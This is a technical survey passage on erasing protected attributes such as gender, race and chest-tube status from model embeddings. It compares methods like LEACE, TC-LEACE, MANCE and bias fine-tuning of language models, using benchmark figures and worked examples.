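LEOPARD works better after an orthogonal version of LEACE has equalised the group means, because the kernel criterion alone removes strong linear signals poorly. The table shows results for this combined version on frozen BERT vectors of the biographies.

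| Method | Gender accuracy of attackers (chance 53.5%) | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |

With 150 dimensions, LEOPARD hid gender slightly better than KRaM and kept 14 points more occupation accuracy. Removing the last two points of gender leakage lowered occupation accuracy by another 11 points. The attackers were standard neural networks from the scikit-learn library, a weaker test than the ten attackers Akbari and colleagues used.

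A user who mainly wants fairer predictions can keep more dimensions. With 250, occupation accuracy was 70.1%, and the gap between women and men fell from 0.156 to 0.106. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.84 to 0.13.

Projection did worse than the nonlinear erasers on race in the dialect tweets. FaRM and KRaM both reduced race accuracy to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%, compared with 57.2% and 70.2% for LEOPARD, a projection method, with 15 dimensions. A projection can only keep or delete a direction, so it removes more information than necessary if the attribute is encoded nonlinearly. For example, if group A has the values ±1 and group B has ±3, a projection must delete the number entirely to hide the group, while a nonlinear eraser could hide its magnitude and keep its sign.

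### MANCE: staying close to natural embeddings

Avitan and colleagues hypothesize that embeddings of real inputs lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the embedding space. If so, edits that move an embedding off this surface would unnecessarily damage other information in it. Their method, MANCE, therefore moves each embedding only in directions in which similar embeddings of real inputs also vary.

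MANCE trains a small neural network to predict z and computes, for each vector, the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. It then applies principal component analysis to the nearest unedited embeddings to find the main directions in which they differ. It projects the direction of fastest change onto these main directions and reduces the vector's component along the result. Each step is at most a fixed fraction of the average distance to the neighbours. After every eight steps, MANCE trains a new network on the edited vectors to find what is still recoverable. The best version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and another linear step that reduces the difference between the groups' covariances.

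The experiments covered 119 settings, of which 39 combined the 13 language models with the three text attributes and 80 used photographs of celebrities. Avitan and colleagues capped the accuracy a method could lose on another attribute, such as occupation when removing gender, and then measured leakage. The table shows the text results with a limit of five points. The last column counts the settings with leakage within half a point of chance, out of those where the method stayed within the limit.

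| Method | Average leakage (points) | Settings at chance |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 13.7 | 8 of 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ without the surface constraint | 10.0 | 11 of 32 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

The fourth row supports the hypothesis, since that version used the same preparation and the same kind of network but could move vectors in any direction. The difference was greatest for gender, which is correlated with occupation. When occupation accuracy could fall by at most five points, MANCE++ brought gender prediction to chance for 12 of the 13 models and Obliviator for none. With a one-point limit, MANCE++ did so for only three. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that Obliviator can reach chance, because Akbari and colleagues set no limit on the loss of occupation accuracy.

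Correlation also made erasure harder in the photographs. When the other attributes were the five most correlated with z, such as lipstick when z was "male", MANCE++ stayed within a three-point limit for 34 of 40 attributes and Obliviator did so for 15. Avitan and colleagues also note that Obliviator may change the number of dimensions, so its output cannot always be fed back into the language model, whereas MANCE keeps the original number.

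### The conditional autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses its input, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from the compressed version. Simai and colleagues also give the decoder the protected attribute. The encoder e turns x into x', a vector of 512 numbers, and the decoder d reconstructs x from x' and z. Training minimises the average of

‖x − d(x', z)‖² + λ HSIC(x', z).

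The decoder receives z separately, so x' can omit z without making reconstruction worse, but must keep everything else that reconstruction requires. This requires no task labels. Simai and colleagues argue that this preserves more information than Obliviator's HSIC terms do, because HSIC depends on the kernel and on scale. For example, halving every number in x' loses no information but can change HSIC.

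The autoencoder kept more occupation accuracy than Obliviator, and it also lost less sentiment accuracy in making predictions about the dialect tweets fairer. When the shares of tweets labelled happy or sad differed by about three points between the dialects, its sentiment accuracy was 69%, compared with 60% for Obliviator without sentiment labels and 67% with them. But Simai and colleagues trained each method five times and reported the run with the best trade-off, so a typical run would probably do somewhat worse.

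The method comes with a theorem. Suppose x is determined by z and by u, which stands for everything worth keeping, and that both can be recovered exactly from x. Suppose also that u and z are independent. If x' is independent of z, the information that x' gives about x is

I(x; x') = H(x | z) − H(x | x', z).

The first term is the uncertainty about x once z is known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once x' is also known. Perfect reconstruction makes the second term zero. The embedding x' then contains all the information in u and none about z. No other embedding independent of z can contain more information about x.

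The assumption that u and z are independent fails for the biographies, because u is correlated with gender if it includes occupation. Simai and colleagues simulated such violations by giving u three coordinates and making z depend increasingly on one of them. Attackers stayed at chance, and the two unrelated coordinates survived almost perfectly, but the related one was gradually lost. This is about the best possible outcome, although real embeddings are far more complicated.

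The theorem also describes an ideal optimum and doesn't show that training a network on a finite sample will reach perfect reconstruction or exact independence. Simai and colleagues therefore compared HSIC between x' and race in the tweets with its values after shuffling the race labels. If x' and race were independent, about one test in 20 would detect dependence by chance. With 1,000 tweets per test, none of the 20 tests for either task detected dependence. With 5,000 tweets, 13 of 20 detected it for the mention task and 10 of 20 for the sentiment task. The trained embeddings therefore still depend on race, but so weakly that detecting the dependence takes thousands of examples.

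### How much perfect erasure can keep

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives the same upper limit without assuming a particular method. If x' is independent of z, then I(x'; x) is at most H(x | z). In the example with ±1 and ±3, x has four equally likely values, so it carries two bits, and one bit remains once the group is known. An eraser that turns −3 into −1 and +3 into +1 keeps that remaining bit, which is the sign, and hides the group completely.

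The limit is reachable here because both groups have the same number of values with the same probabilities. If −3 made up 90% of group B, the edited value −1 would be more common in group B and would partly reveal the group. To prevent this, the eraser would have to map some values at random, which loses information. The paper's method does this while trying to lose as little information as possible. In tests on synthetic data, it reached the limit when the groups' distributions matched. FaRM and KRaM erased the attribute but lost much of the other information, while INLP and LEACE kept that information but leaked the attribute.

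These guarantees require a finite set of possible embeddings, no overlap between the groups' embeddings, and known distributions. With real embeddings of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, researchers have to estimate the distributions from a sample, so perfect erasure is no longer certain.

Keeping the maximum amount of information also doesn't guarantee utility. Suppose the eraser instead turns −3 into +1 and +3 into −1. It still hides the group and keeps one bit about x. But +1 now comes from a positive value in group A and a negative value in group B, so a classifier that doesn't know the group can only guess the original sign. The autoencoder theorem allows the same problem, and Simai and colleagues need an extra assumption to rule it out. Their measured occupation accuracy is therefore better evidence of utility than the theorem.

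### What "at chance" means

An attacker may perform at chance because the information is gone or because the attacker failed to extract it. Akbari and colleagues found the second case when they trained a single four-layer network as the eraser. Their neural-network attackers predicted gender no better than chance, but a support vector machine was about 80% accurate. The neural networks reached a similar accuracy after the number of dimensions was reduced. The embeddings still contained gender information after erasure, but in a form that made the neural networks hard to train.

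The choice of attacker matters for the newer methods too. On the mention task, where chance is 50.1%, a four-layer network predicted race from the autoencoder's vectors with 52.9% accuracy, but a method that looks up the most similar known examples reached 57.3%. On the biographies, where chance is 53.7%, three kinds of attacker reached between 54.3% and 56.8%. The MANCE results rely on one kind of small neural network, trained on at most 7,200 examples per text setting. A company that releases edited vectors could face attackers with better classifiers and far more data.

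### Erasing an attribute without labels for it

All the erasers above need z for each person in the fitting sample. Organisations often lack such labels, or may not be allowed to collect them. *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations* (2023) relaxed this requirement with a method that works when attribute information is available but not matched to individual texts. The method estimates which attribute value goes with which text, then applies SAL or INLP. It could harm the main task when the attribute and the task label had similar frequencies, probably because the matching step can then confuse the two.

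*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) replaces the labels with written profiles of users. Its method, H-SAL, computes the covariance between the embeddings and vector representations of the profiles, then removes the directions in which the two covary most. A sharp drop in the strength of these directions suggests how many to remove. The paper reports that H-SAL reduces bias more than SAL does, and attributes this to user information being spread over many directions.

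A profile can reveal interests and skills as well as gender or race, so H-SAL may also remove information that the task needs. H-SAL is linear, so it offers no guarantee against nonlinear attackers. Researchers also still need at least a small sample labeled for an attribute to measure how much of it remains.

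## Chest radiographs: when the attribute is tied to the diagnosis

The nonlinear erasers tested on the biographies are designed to make x' independent of z across the whole sample. If z is closely tied to the task, this can remove information the task needs and still leave z recoverable among people with the same task label. He and colleagues showed both problems in a medical case.

A hospital wants to share embeddings of chest X-rays so that other institutions can train classifiers to detect pneumothorax (y), a collection of air between the lung and the chest wall that can collapse the lung. The hospital wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube (z), because a tube reveals past invasive treatment. The attacker could be one of the other institutions. It knows which of its own patients had tubes, so it can train a classifier on their embeddings and apply it to those of other hospitals'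 patients.

A chest tube is a common treatment for pneumothorax, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the pneumothorax. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, tested a pneumothorax classifier with an overall AUROC of 0.87. It scored 0.94 on cases with a tube but only 0.77 on cases without one, and untreated cases are the dangerous ones. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found a similar gap, 0.85 with a tube and 0.77 without. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) found the shortcut in MedCLIP, a newer model. Probes on its late layers gave healthy lungs higher confidence scores for pneumothorax if the image showed a tube. Removing information about the tube from an embedding might therefore improve diagnosis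 as well as privacy.

### What the diagnosis alone reveals

He and colleagues used radiographs from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, in which experts had marked both conditions.

| | Tube | No tube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 | 3,196 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 | 16,041 |
| Total | 1,423 | 17,814 | 19,237 |

Anyone who knows the diagnosis can already guess who has a tube. Pneumothorax is present in 88.1% of the images with a tube (1,253 of 1,423) and 10.9% of those without (1,943 of 17,814). Suppose an attacker has no embeddings and simply ranks patients with pneumothorax above the rest. Draw one image with a tube and one without:

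- With probability 0.881 × 0.891 = 0.785, only the image with the tube shows pneumothorax, and the ranking is right.
- With probability 0.881 × 0.109 + 0.119 × 0.891 = 0.202, both images have the same diagnosis. This is a tie, which counts one half.

The AUROC is therefore 0.785 + 0.101 = 0.886. The same figure comes from the shorter formula 0.5 + β/2, where β = 0.881 − 0.109 = 0.77 measures the association between tube and diagnosis.

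No edit to the embeddings can prevent this inference if recipients are meant to learn the diagnosis. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, argued that such guesses should be counted separately from what a model leaks. When they tried to identify Hispanic people in a large dataset using 5,000 other records and no access to the model, 62% of their 100 most confident guesses were right, compared with 60% when they could query the model. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, call what the label y itself reveals the "fundamental leakage" of a task. They also proved that, if no image determines the label with certainty, a useful embedding must reveal more than this about some attribute. Their theorem considers all possible attributes together, so it doesn't rule out protecting a particular one,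 such as the tube.

He and colleagues measured conditional leakage, which is what x' reveals about the tube beyond what the diagnosis reveals, using a conditional AUROC. This metric compares only images with the same diagnosis, so an attacker who knows only the diagnosis scores 0.5.

The figure of 0.886 is also the highest score an attacker can reach from x' if x' reveals nothing about the tube beyond the diagnosis. A higher score therefore proves conditional leakage. The unedited embeddings have this leakage, because an attacker reached 0.934 without being given the diagnosis. A score below 0.886 does not rule out leakage, since the attacker may rank patients with different diagnoses badly but patients with the same diagnosis well.

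### Why equal means force a leak

LEACE gives patients with and without a tube the same mean embedding. He and colleagues proved that this is incompatible with hiding the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, unless the embedding loses its linear signal for the diagnosis. The argument uses only averages:

1. Take any linear score computed from x'. Suppose that its average depends only on the diagnosis, so that it is g₁ for patients with pneumothorax and g₀ for the others, whether or not they have a tube.
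2. Since 88% of patients with a tube have pneumothorax, their average score is 0.88g₁ + 0.12g₀. For patients without a tube, it is 0.11g₁ + 0.89g₀.
3. The difference between these averages is 0.77(g₁ − g₀).
4. Equal mean embeddings make this difference zero for every linear score, so g₁ must equal g₀. The score then has the same average with and without pneumothorax.

A linear score that still separates the diagnoses on average must therefore break the assumption in step 1, so its average must differ between patients with and without a tube in at least one diagnosis group. The same holds for any nonzero association between tube and diagnosis, although a weak association requires only a small difference.

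An invented embedding with just two coordinates, x = (y, z), shows how the leak arises. The first coordinate is 1 if the patient has pneumothorax and the second is 1 if the patient has a tube. With the hospital's frequencies, the only information that LEACE keeps is the quantity y − 0.77z, which takes four values:

| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.23 | 1 |
| No pneumothorax | −0.77 | 0 |

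The average is 0.11 both with and without a tube, as LEACE guarantees. But among patients with pneumothorax, a value of 0.23 means a tube and 1 means no tube. The diagnosis is also harder to detect with a linear score, because a treated pneumothorax is now much closer to a healthy lung than an untreated one is. A nonlinear classifier can still recover both the tube and the diagnosis exactly, because each of the four values corresponds to a single combination of the two.

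A stronger eraser cannot avoid the conflict. He and colleagues also proved a version of the result for whole distributions instead of averages. If x' is fully independent of the tube and carries any information about the diagnosis, then x' must reveal something about the tube once the diagnosis is known. This applies to Obliviator and the other nonlinear erasers whenever they achieve full independence and the tube and diagnosis are associated. SPLINCE, which preserves the covariance with the diagnosis, has the same problem as LEACE.

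Conditional leakage can occur even when y and z are not associated, as in the earlier exclusive-or example of two coin flips, where x' reveals z only to someone who knows y. The association only determines whether a useful embedding *must* leak this way after global erasure.

### Two audits that miss the leak

The main experiment used RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs that represents each image as 768 numbers. He and colleagues applied LEACE, and the resulting embeddings passed two common checks. A linear probe for the tube had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, which LEACE guarantees. On new patients, an attacker without the diagnosis reached an AUROC of 0.804, well below the 0.886 from predicting the tube using the diagnosis alone.

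An attacker given the LEACE-edited embeddings and the diagnosis predicted the tube label with a conditional AUROC of 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797). When He and colleagues shuffled the tube labels within each diagnosis in the attacker's training data, the scores rarely exceeded 0.578, so noise is not a plausible explanation. The unedited embeddings gave 0.870, so LEACE removed only about a quarter of the attacker's advantage over chance. Most of the remaining leak was nonlinear, but a linear attacker still reached 0.606.

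This test gives the attacker the true diagnosis, which a hospital might not release. He and colleagues chose this setup because it is the cautious assumption and because it isolates what the vectors reveal beyond the diagnosis. It is also close to a realistic attack, since recipients are meant to use the vectors to predict the diagnosis.

In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) compared an attack with a label-only baseline for a system that transmits compressed images. The task was to detect smiling in photographs of celebrities, and the protected attribute, z, was whether the person was male. Their attacker was right 54.8% of the time, compared with 58.0% for the best guess from the smile label alone. They concluded that the vectors reveal no more about the attribute than the task prediction does.

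Their own figures cast doubt on this conclusion. Another attacker, who saw only the system's smile predictions, was right 57.4% of the time. The system computes those predictions from the same vectors, so a better attack on the vectors should do at least as well. A version of the system with no privacy mechanism also passed the check, at 56.9%. Similarly, in the hospital experiment, a nonlinear classifier trained only to diagnose pneumothorax from the LEACE-edited vectors ranked patients by tube status with an AUROC of 0.880, while the attacker trained to predict tube status reached 0.804. The attack therefore understated what the vectors reveal even without the diagnosis, although 0.880 would still have passed.

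### Who pays for the erasure

LEACE reduced the AUROC of a linear pneumothorax classifier from 0.907 to 0.731, but that of a small neural network only from 0.918 to 0.897. As in the two-coordinate example, the embeddings still contained information about the diagnosis, but linear classifiers could no longer detect it well.

Nearly three quarters of the linear loss came from comparisons in which only one image showed a tube. Almost all of these compare a treated pneumothorax with an image that shows neither a pneumothorax nor a tube. They make up 39% of all comparisons between a patient with pneumothorax and one without, and the classifier's AUROC on them fell from 0.949 to 0.614. Nearly all the other comparisons pair an untreated pneumothorax with an image that shows neither, and the AUROC on those fell from 0.886 to 0.808.

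LEACE did more than remove the shortcut. The original classifier was better at detecting treated cases than untreated ones, but after the edit it was much worse at detecting the treated ones. It also became worse at detecting untreated cases, which matter most to a doctor.

A hospital can estimate this loss before editing anything. Suppose the scores are normally distributed, with the same spread in all four groups, and the two diagnoses lie Δ standard deviations apart whether or not there is a tube. Equalising the means changes the AUROC for treated cases against images with neither condition from

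Φ(Δ/√2) to Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With β = 0.77, an AUROC of 0.89 would fall to about 0.61. Using a version that allows Δ to differ between the groups, He and colleagues predicted a loss of 0.146 from all comparisons between an image with a tube and one without. The measured loss was 0.128. The prediction was somewhat too high because LEACE equalises the means only approximately in new patients.

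### Erasing within each diagnosis

He and colleagues then changed what the eraser tries to equalise. Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) gives patients with and without a tube the same mean embedding within each diagnosis, and lets the overall means differ. It works as follows:

1. Compute the covariance between x and z separately for patients without and with pneumothorax. This gives two vectors, c₀ and c₁.
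2. Whiten the embeddings, as LEACE does, using the covariance matrix of all patients together.
3. Remove the directions that correspond to c₀ and c₁, then undo the whitening.

LEACE removes one direction, while TC-LEACE removes up to two because a tube may shift the embedding differently in the two diagnosis groups. Fitting TC-LEACE requires labels for both y and z, but the same edit then applies to every image without either label. Eid and colleagues had also erased within task labels, but their method fits a separate projection for each label and must predict the label before choosing one.

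In the two-coordinate example, TC-LEACE leaves the diagnosis coordinate unchanged. It replaces the tube coordinate with the share of patients with that diagnosis who have a tube, which is 0.392 with pneumothorax and 0.011 without. The edited embedding then contains no more information about the tube than the diagnosis does.

LEACE makes average linear scores the same in both groups. This resembles demographic parity, a fairness standard that requires equal shares of positive predictions. TC-LEACE makes the averages the same in both groups among people with the same true label, which is closer to requiring equal error rates.

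All figures in the table are AUROCs for RAD-DINO embeddings of new patients. "Neither" means an image with no pneumothorax and no tube.

| | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Treated pneumothorax against neither, linear | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Untreated pneumothorax against neither, linear | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
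| Tube, attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube within the same diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube within the same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear classifier's loss, and conditional leakage stayed about the same. It also reduced the difference in AUROC between treated and untreated cases to 0.033, from 0.063 before any edit. But an attacker without the diagnosis did better against TC-LEACE than against LEACE, so TC-LEACE would appear leakier in the usual audit. The increase reflects the association between tube and diagnosis, which TC-LEACE is designed to keep.

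Linear attackers did slightly better against TC-LEACE than against LEACE, even though TC-LEACE should stop them within each diagnosis. The difference arose among patients without pneumothorax, where the linear attacker scored 0.651 after TC-LEACE and 0.608 after LEACE. Only 170 images in the whole dataset show a tube without pneumothorax, so the eraser had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from about 100 of them. These few images also account for about half of the comparisons in the conditional AUROC, because each is compared with thousands of images that show neither a tube nor pneumothorax.

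A further experiment by He and colleagues supports this explanation. They fitted the erasers on the same embeddings that the hospital would release, which removes most of the sampling error. After TC-LEACE, the linear attacker scored 0.502 without pneumothorax and 0.483 with it, compared with 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE. The neural-network attacker fell to 0.655 with TC-LEACE and 0.740 with LEACE. A hospital that releases a fixed collection of images could therefore get noticeably better protection from TC-LEACE, though not enough to hide the tube.

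He and colleagues repeated the main test with BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text, and DINOv2, a general image model. TC-LEACE again avoided about three quarters of the linear loss. Conditional leakage was 0.023 and 0.025 higher than with LEACE. Both increases were within the margin of 0.0785 that they had set in advance, but that margin is wide. It reflects how much their attack's score varies by chance in a small sample, so the test could have missed a modest loss of privacy.

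### How orthogonalisation can add information about the attribute

A simpler edit increased conditional leakage compared with leaving the embeddings unedited. Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*. The method uses a linear regression to predict each coordinate of the embedding from the patient's age, sex and race, then keeps only the part that the regression fails to predict. With a single attribute and two groups, this subtracts each group's mean from the embeddings in that group. Unlike LEACE, the method needs the protected attributes of every patient whose embedding it edits.

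In tests on two large collections of chest X-rays, the method seemed to work well. On one set of embeddings, a linear classifier's AUROC for sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507, while the average AUROC for diagnoses fell by only about 1%. The attributes also had no remaining linear effect on predicted diagnoses, but the regression guarantees that result. All of these tests used linear models, and none was run separately on patients with the same diagnosis.

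He and colleagues applied the method to tube status and attacked the result with a neural network that knew the diagnosis.

| Conditional AUROC | Unedited | Orthogonalised |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.944 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.880 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.946 |

The reason is easiest to see in an embedding that contains only the diagnosis, x = y, and so has no conditional leakage. Its mean is 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for those without. After subtracting these means, patients with pneumothorax have the value 0.12 if they have a tube and 0.89 if they don't. For patients without pneumothorax, the values are −0.88 and −0.11. The edit has added tube status to an embedding that contained only the diagnosis. LEACE would instead reduce this embedding to a constant, which reveals neither the tube status nor the diagnosis.

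The damage depends on how strongly the attribute is associated with the diagnosis. Sex and race are probably much less strongly associated with most diagnoses than a chest tube is with pneumothorax, so these figures don't show that orthogonalisation does similar harm when used as Weber and colleagues intended.

### Eighty-five pairs of face attributes

The hospital evidence comes from one pair of attributes, in data that He and colleagues had explored before fixing their hypotheses. To test whether the results hold more widely, they used CelebA, which contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities labelled for 40 attributes. They chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as z, and 85 pairs had enough images in every combination. The association β ranged in size from almost 0 to 0.684 (for smiling and high cheekbones). Few of these attributes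 are sensitive in themselves, so they serve only as stand-ins for protected attributes. The embeddings came from four general image models: CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE.

After LEACE, a linear probe again scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. On photographs of new people, linear attackers averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the model, and neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903. Attackers who knew the task label had a conditional AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the conditional leakage, considerably more than in the hospital data.

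The predicted loss for the linear classifier after LEACE was also accurate, off by less than 0.003 on average for comparisons between images that differ in z. The loss was small, at 0.011 to 0.014, because most of the pairs were only weakly associated.

One hypothesis failed. He and colleagues had predicted that TC-LEACE would reduce this loss compared with LEACE, without increasing conditional leakage beyond a set margin. Conditional leakage stayed within the margin and was slightly lower with TC-LEACE for all four models. The loss fell to between 0.004 and 0.007, but the reduction was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing twelve hypotheses, which raised the p-values from 0.014–0.039 to 0.056–0.109.

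The benefit of TC-LEACE over LEACE varied with the strength of the association between y and z. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss. It made almost no difference in the middle third and did very slightly worse than LEACE in the weakest third, where it may remove two directions and has little association to preserve. He and colleagues had not planned a separate test of the strongest third, so this evidence is weaker than a planned test would provide, but it agrees with the theory and the hospital results. TC-LEACE therefore seems worth using only when y and z are strongly associated.

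Neither eraser stopped a neural network from recovering the attribute on either dataset. He and colleagues tested only linear methods, and they prove that independence across the whole population, the goal of existing nonlinear erasers, is the wrong target here. A nonlinear eraser could in principle aim for independence within each diagnosis instead, but it would need enough examples of every combination, including the rare patients with a tube and no pneumothorax. He and colleagues recommend that hospitals concerned about nonlinear attackers use either this kind of eraser or controls outside the embedding, such as restricted access and data-use agreements.

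## Fine-tuned language models: fairer answers, gender still encoded

LEACE and TC-LEACE edit finished embeddings without changing the model. To make a language model's answers less biased, developers more often fine-tune the model. The training examples specify what the model should write, but not what its internal vectors may encode.

### Gender-swapped texts, neutral answers and LoRA

Counterfactual data augmentation adds gender-swapped copies of the training texts, as Dawkins did for coreference systems. The copy of "she is a nurse" reads "he is a nurse", so the pronoun no longer helps to predict the occupation. The swap doesn't change clues to gender that are missing from the developer's list of gendered words.

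Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with preferred answers, to make those answers more probable. In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 12,000 such pairs from five datasets on gender bias. The datasets include WinoBias, which contains sentences about occupations with an ambiguous pronoun, and BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups.

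Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, so they used low-rank adapters (LoRA). LoRA leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W' = W + sBA,

where s is a fixed scale and training adjusts only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 128, the value Bouchouchi and colleagues chose, B and A together contain about 1 million.

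### Fine-tuning with a penalty on the vectors

Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, combined fine-tuning with the idea behind projection. Their training objective refers directly to the vectors in the hidden layers:

0.2 × Σ (v_a · x'_t)² + 0.8 × Σ ‖x'_w − x_w‖².

In the first sum, x'_t is the vector of a word that should be neutral, such as "doctor", and v_a is the average vector of a gendered word, such as "she". The sum is zero when the vector of every neutral word is perpendicular to every v_a. The second sum covers all words in sentences that contain a gendered word, and penalises moving their vectors away from their original values.

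The penalty requires more than neutrality. Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding marks people and the second marks gender, so that "she" is (1, 1) and "he" is (1, −1). A vector of (1, 0) for "nurse" is equally similar to both, but the penalty is zero only at (0, 0), where the vector no longer marks a nurse as a person.

Kaneko and Bollegala measured bias with the Sentence Encoder Association Test, which applies WEAT to whole sentences. Fine-tuning reduced RoBERTa's effect sizes on the three gender tests from 1.21 to 0.51, from 1.34 to 0.15 and from 1.01 to 0.02, but its average score on five language tasks also fell, from 80.6 to 68.7. BERT lost only about one point, and its bias scores fell less. When they repeated the procedure with randomly chosen words, RoBERTa's average fell to 66.5, so the fine-tuning itself, rather than the loss of gender information, probably caused most of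 the drop.

A model can score low on an association test and still encode gender, as the experiments on word embeddings had already found. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) trained new probes on BERT and RoBERTa after this kind of fine-tuning and judged the fine-tuning ineffective at reducing encoded gender (*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*).

### The same prompts for outputs and vectors

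Earlier comparisons of encoded and expressed bias often used different texts for each, so it was hard to tell whether the two were related. Bouchouchi and colleagues used the same prompts for both. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 and gemma-7b-it, which are open models and small by 2026 standards.

Each prompt was the start of a text about someone of unstated gender, such as "My friend is a nurse". Six neutral subjects and ten completions per prompt gave 60 completions for each of 14 professions. A larger Llama model labelled every completion as female, male or neutral, using only explicit signs such as pronouns. The expressed bias of a profession is

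b = (female − male) / (female + male + neutral).

Before fine-tuning, "electrician" had a score of −0.90 in the Llama model. One female, 55 male and four neutral completions would give that score. After fine-tuning, the score was −0.17, which could come from two female, 12 male and 46 neutral completions, or from 25 female and 35 male ones. Both are possible because neutral completions and an even split between female and male ones count as equally unbiased.

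To summarise all the professions, Bouchouchi and colleagues computed polarisation, the average of

|b − μ| / (1 + |μ|),

where μ is the mean of b over the professions. Polarisation is high if a model writes about female nurses and male electricians. It is zero if the model calls everyone "he", so it measures stereotyping between professions and ignores a general preference for one gender.

Fine-tuning brought polarisation for professions and sports close to the level of the control topics, which were months, languages, diseases and colours. The effect was weaker in Mistral. General ability hardly changed. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 50.1% to 50.6%, and its score on an instruction-following test went from 44.5% to 43.1%.

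To assess encoded bias, the researchers projected the vector of the prompt's last token at each layer onto a gender direction estimated from pairs such as woman/man. They measured how widely the professions spread along that direction, relative to the average length of the vectors. As a baseline, they repeated the calculation with 200 random directions.

Fine-tuning reduced encoded bias, contrary to the paper's title, but by less than it reduced expressed bias. In a middle-to-late layer of Llama, "nurse" and "librarian" remained on the female side and "electrician" and "programmer" on the male side, slightly closer together than before. Across the layers, the spread of the professions moved towards the random baseline but stayed above it. The order of the professions also survived, with their positions in the fine-tuned model's vectors still correlating strongly with the original model's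 expressed bias.

### Stereotypes that come back

When Bouchouchi and colleagues added an instruction that invited stereotyped descriptions, polarisation returned to roughly its original level or higher, so the fine-tuned models could still produce the stereotypes. This is weaker evidence of hidden bias in ordinary use, because any model needs information about the stereotypes to follow such an instruction.

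Ordinary writing tasks are a better test, and the results on them were mixed. The models wrote bedtime stories and short reading texts for English learners, again about someone in a given profession. Fine-tuning reduced Llama's polarisation from 0.28 to 0.08 on the reading texts but brought no reduction on the stories, even without the adversarial instruction.

The published examples suggest that this may be because fine-tuning taught the model to avoid mentioning gender when that is easy, but not to choose genders more evenly when a character needs one. After fine-tuning, Llama's reading text about a librarian described librarians in general, without a gendered pronoun, but its bedtime story about a nurse needed a main character and used a woman called Emma.

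### Removing the gender direction instead

Bouchouchi and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with editing the vectors. While the model ran, they removed the component along a gender direction v from every token's vector at every layer, using a separate v for each layer. Bolukbasi and colleagues had applied the same projection to word embeddings. The method needs no training beyond estimating the directions. The table shows polarisation for professions in Llama.

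| Condition | Direction kept | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned model, adversarial instruction | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Removing one direction per layer from the original model reduced expressed bias about as much as fine-tuning on 12,000 examples did. It also reduced bias in the fine-tuned model under the adversarial instruction, where fine-tuning alone had failed. In the bedtime stories, it clearly reduced bias in both cases.

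These results are good evidence that the models use the direction when they choose a gender, since a direction that merely correlated with the outputs could be removed without changing them. They don't establish that editing is better overall, because the researchers report general-ability scores for the fine-tuned models but not for the edited ones. Removing a gender direction could also make a model worse at using "she" for a waitress or a grandmother. LEACE weakened this kind of factual association in the tests of SPLINCE described earlier.

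### A score along one direction is not an attack

Bouchouchi and colleagues did not train a new attacker on the whole vector, so their experiment does not show how much gender someone could recover after either treatment. A lower score along v could mean that the model encodes less gender or that the gender information has moved to other directions. After the projection, the score is zero by construction, as direct bias was for edited word embeddings.

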